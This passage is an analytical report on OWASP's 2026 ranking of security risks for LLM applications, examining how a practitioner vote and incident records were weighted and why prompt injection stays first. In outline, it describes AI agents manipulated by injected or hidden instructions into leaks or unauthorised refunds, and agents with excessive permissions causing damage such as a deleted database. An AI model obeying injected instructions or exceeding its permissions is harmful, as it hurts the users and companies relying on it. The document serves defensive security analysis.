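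Even experts found it hard to classify the failures. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked which failure mode each scenario illustrated. As a result, the researchers moved two scenarios to a different category and noted additional plausible failure modes for four more. These six made up a quarter of the scenarios. The researchers had written each scenario to illustrate a particular failure, whereas real incident reports are usually much less clear-cut.

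### How OWASP combined a vote with incident records

OWASP's list of the top ten security risks for LLM applications is partly a survey too. It has always depended on the judgement of security practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked that judgement against records of what had gone wrong. The security company ReversingLabs describes the procedure, partly from an interview with Steve Wilson, who founded the project:

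1. Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most.
2. The project team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI.
3. Software classifiers read the records and found that 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to sort by type of risk.
4. The team combined the two results, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the records one-quarter.

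Wilson said the project had enough data to influence the ranking for the first time in three years. When the project published its first list, the risks were purely theoretical.

OWASP calls all these records incidents, but many of them may not be incidents in the OECD's sense. A vulnerability database lists software flaws, which researchers often report before anyone has exploited them. It also normally has one entry per flaw, however many companies use the affected program, while a harm database may have separate entries for several false answers from the same model.

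### Where the vote and the records disagreed

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security testing software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describe how four of the risks fared.

| Risk | Vote | Records | Final place, 2026 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
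| Sensitive information disclosure | High | High | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 3 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 | 9 |

The other six also changed rank. Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, from tenth to sixth. Four fell one place each: supply chain to fourth, data poisoning to fifth, hidden context exposure to eighth, and vector weaknesses to ninth. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last.

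A risk can fall in a ranked list even as it gets worse, because its place depends on the other risks in the list. In 2026, OWASP widened its entry on improper output handling to include more ways for a program to misuse a model's output. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the entry fell because those above it had become more urgent.

### Does strong defence explain the low count for prompt injection?

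OWASP kept prompt injection in first place despite its low count in incident records, explaining that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the records understate the danger because companies spend money on preventing attacks, so a low count is not a reason to remove those defenses.

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injections in the incident records to strong defences. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning could defend almost any ranking against contrary evidence. OWASP could have cited a large number of prompt injections as proof of the danger, and someone who believed that data poisoning was the greatest risk could explain a small number of poisoning incidents in the same way.

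Other statements about the list also fit poorly with this explanation. If the defences were good enough to push prompt injection out of the top ten, attackers would presumably find it harder to get through. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route. Attackers have succeeded against every model in Gray Swan's public contests.

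OWASP's explanation could still be right if the important defences are outside the model. If an attacker manipulates the shop's assistant but the payment system blocks the refund, the attack has worked on the model but done no harm. Such near misses seldom appear in public databases.

Data on attempted attacks would help settle the question. If defence is the reason, companies' filter logs should contain many blocked injections, and companies with weak defences should suffer more successful attacks than those with strong ones. Public databases don't record blocked attempts or the strength of each victim's defences, so they can't show either pattern.

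### Under-reporting and classification by outcome

Companies may also fail to notice prompt injections, especially indirect ones, or choose not to report them. Because companies under-report every kind of failure, this could explain the ranking only if under-reporting were worse for prompt injection than for the risks above it. That is plausible for misinformation, because the person who receives a false answer can see it and may complain or sue, but less plausible for leaks, many of which go unnoticed.

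A third explanation is that incidents are classified by their result. Suppose that 40 incidents began with a prompt injection, and that 25 of these ended in a data leak and 15 in an unauthorised payment. If each incident gets one label and the label describes the outcome, the records will show 25 data leaks, 15 cases of excessive agency and no prompt injections. If the label describes how the attacker got in, they will show 40 prompt injections.

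OWASP's diagram of the ten risks suggests that this could easily happen. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, Eric (2026) explains that the diagram arranges the risks in three rings. The outer ring contains the ways into an application, the middle ring contains weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the centre contains the final harm. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, though it can also be a way in. One attack can therefore pass through several of the ten risks before it does harm.

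Leaving out the 1,075 records that lacked enough detail could also have affected the results. A short report of a customer data leak, for example, might not mention the hidden instruction that caused it. The classifiers would tend to drop such records or, if they kept them, count them as leaks. If the classifiers regularly confused two categories, as any automated grader can, the totals for both would also change.

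All three explanations may be partly true. Classification requires the fewest assumptions, because prompt injection is an attack method, and reporters and victims usually start from the damage. It would also help explain why leaks and excessive agency rank so high in the records. A team could test it by having people read a few hundred records and label the attack method and the result in each.

### Why practitioners may have underrated misinformation

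Conversely, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident records. According to Invicti, this was the widest gap in the list. OWASP says that a model's confident answer increasingly leads to a decision or a tool call, so "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" more often than practitioners assume. Invicti concludes that many teams still judge the risk by how people used LLMs in the past, when a person read each answer.

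OWASP's voters may also have put false answers near the bottom because they are security practitioners, who spend their time on attackers. A false refund deadline involves no attacker, so many of them may regard it as somebody else's job. The other two surveys support this explanation. Business leaders chose inaccuracy as a relevant risk more often than any other, and members of the public were widely aware of hallucinations.

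Incident records may exaggerate how common misinformation is, since harm databases rely on the news and false answers make good stories. But many false answers are never reported, which leads to an undercount. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

Practitioners who put prompt injection first may also have been thinking of the worst case, which a count of incidents doesn't measure. That would partly explain why the vote and the records disagree.

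### How the choice of weights affects the ranking

OWASP's project leaders gave the vote three-quarters of the weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because a single unusual year of incidents could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered the remaining quarter enough for incident records to move a risk by a tier when they differ widely from the vote.

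Much depends on this choice. Suppose prompt injection gets 100 points from the voters and 10 from the incident records, while misinformation gets 20 and 90.

| Weight of vote / records | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% / 50% | 55 | 55 |
| 25% / 75% | 32.5 | 72.5 |

Prompt injection ranks far above misinformation with OWASP's weights, level with it when the weights are equal, and far below it when they are reversed. The opinions and incidents are the same in every row.

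The final ranking also depends on how OWASP combined the two results. If OWASP had averaged the places, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. A risk in second place on both lists would have scored 2 and ranked above it. Since prompt injection stayed first, OWASP probably combined scores that reflect how strongly people voted, rather than places.

Giving the vote more weight than the incident records is defensible for this first attempt, because the records come from different kinds of database and contain little about new attacks. However, using the same two weights for all ten risks would only make sense if the records were equally informative about each one, but they are more informative about failures people can see, such as false answers, than about attacks that leave almost no trace. A reader deciding what to test should look at the two rankings separately,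 because a risk near the top of either deserves attention.

The voters' interests are another reason to treat the vote with caution. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the 2026 project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) welcomed four new sponsors, including the security companies WitnessAI and Evoke Security, and quoted executives who praised the list. People who sell protection against attacks have a reason to consider attacks important, but they also know a lot about them. Their interest is therefore a reason to check their ranking against other evidence, as OWASP has begun to do, rather than to dismiss it.

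### Excessive agency, where opinion and records agree

Excessive agency is one of the list's better-supported results, because it ranked high in both the vote and the incident records. The two sources aren't fully independent, since a well-publicised case such as the deletion of PocketOS's database could have influenced voters and also entered the records. Classifying incidents by outcome could also have raised the count for excessive agency. But the AI Index survey adds some support from a different group of people, since autonomous or unintended actions had the widest gap between concern and mitigation.

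Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. He objects to the restriction but doesn't dispute the evidence that agents with broad permissions do damage. His argument may have some merit for an agent that maintains software, but it is much weaker for the shop's assistant, which can report a broken order lookup without being able to issue a $5,000 refund.
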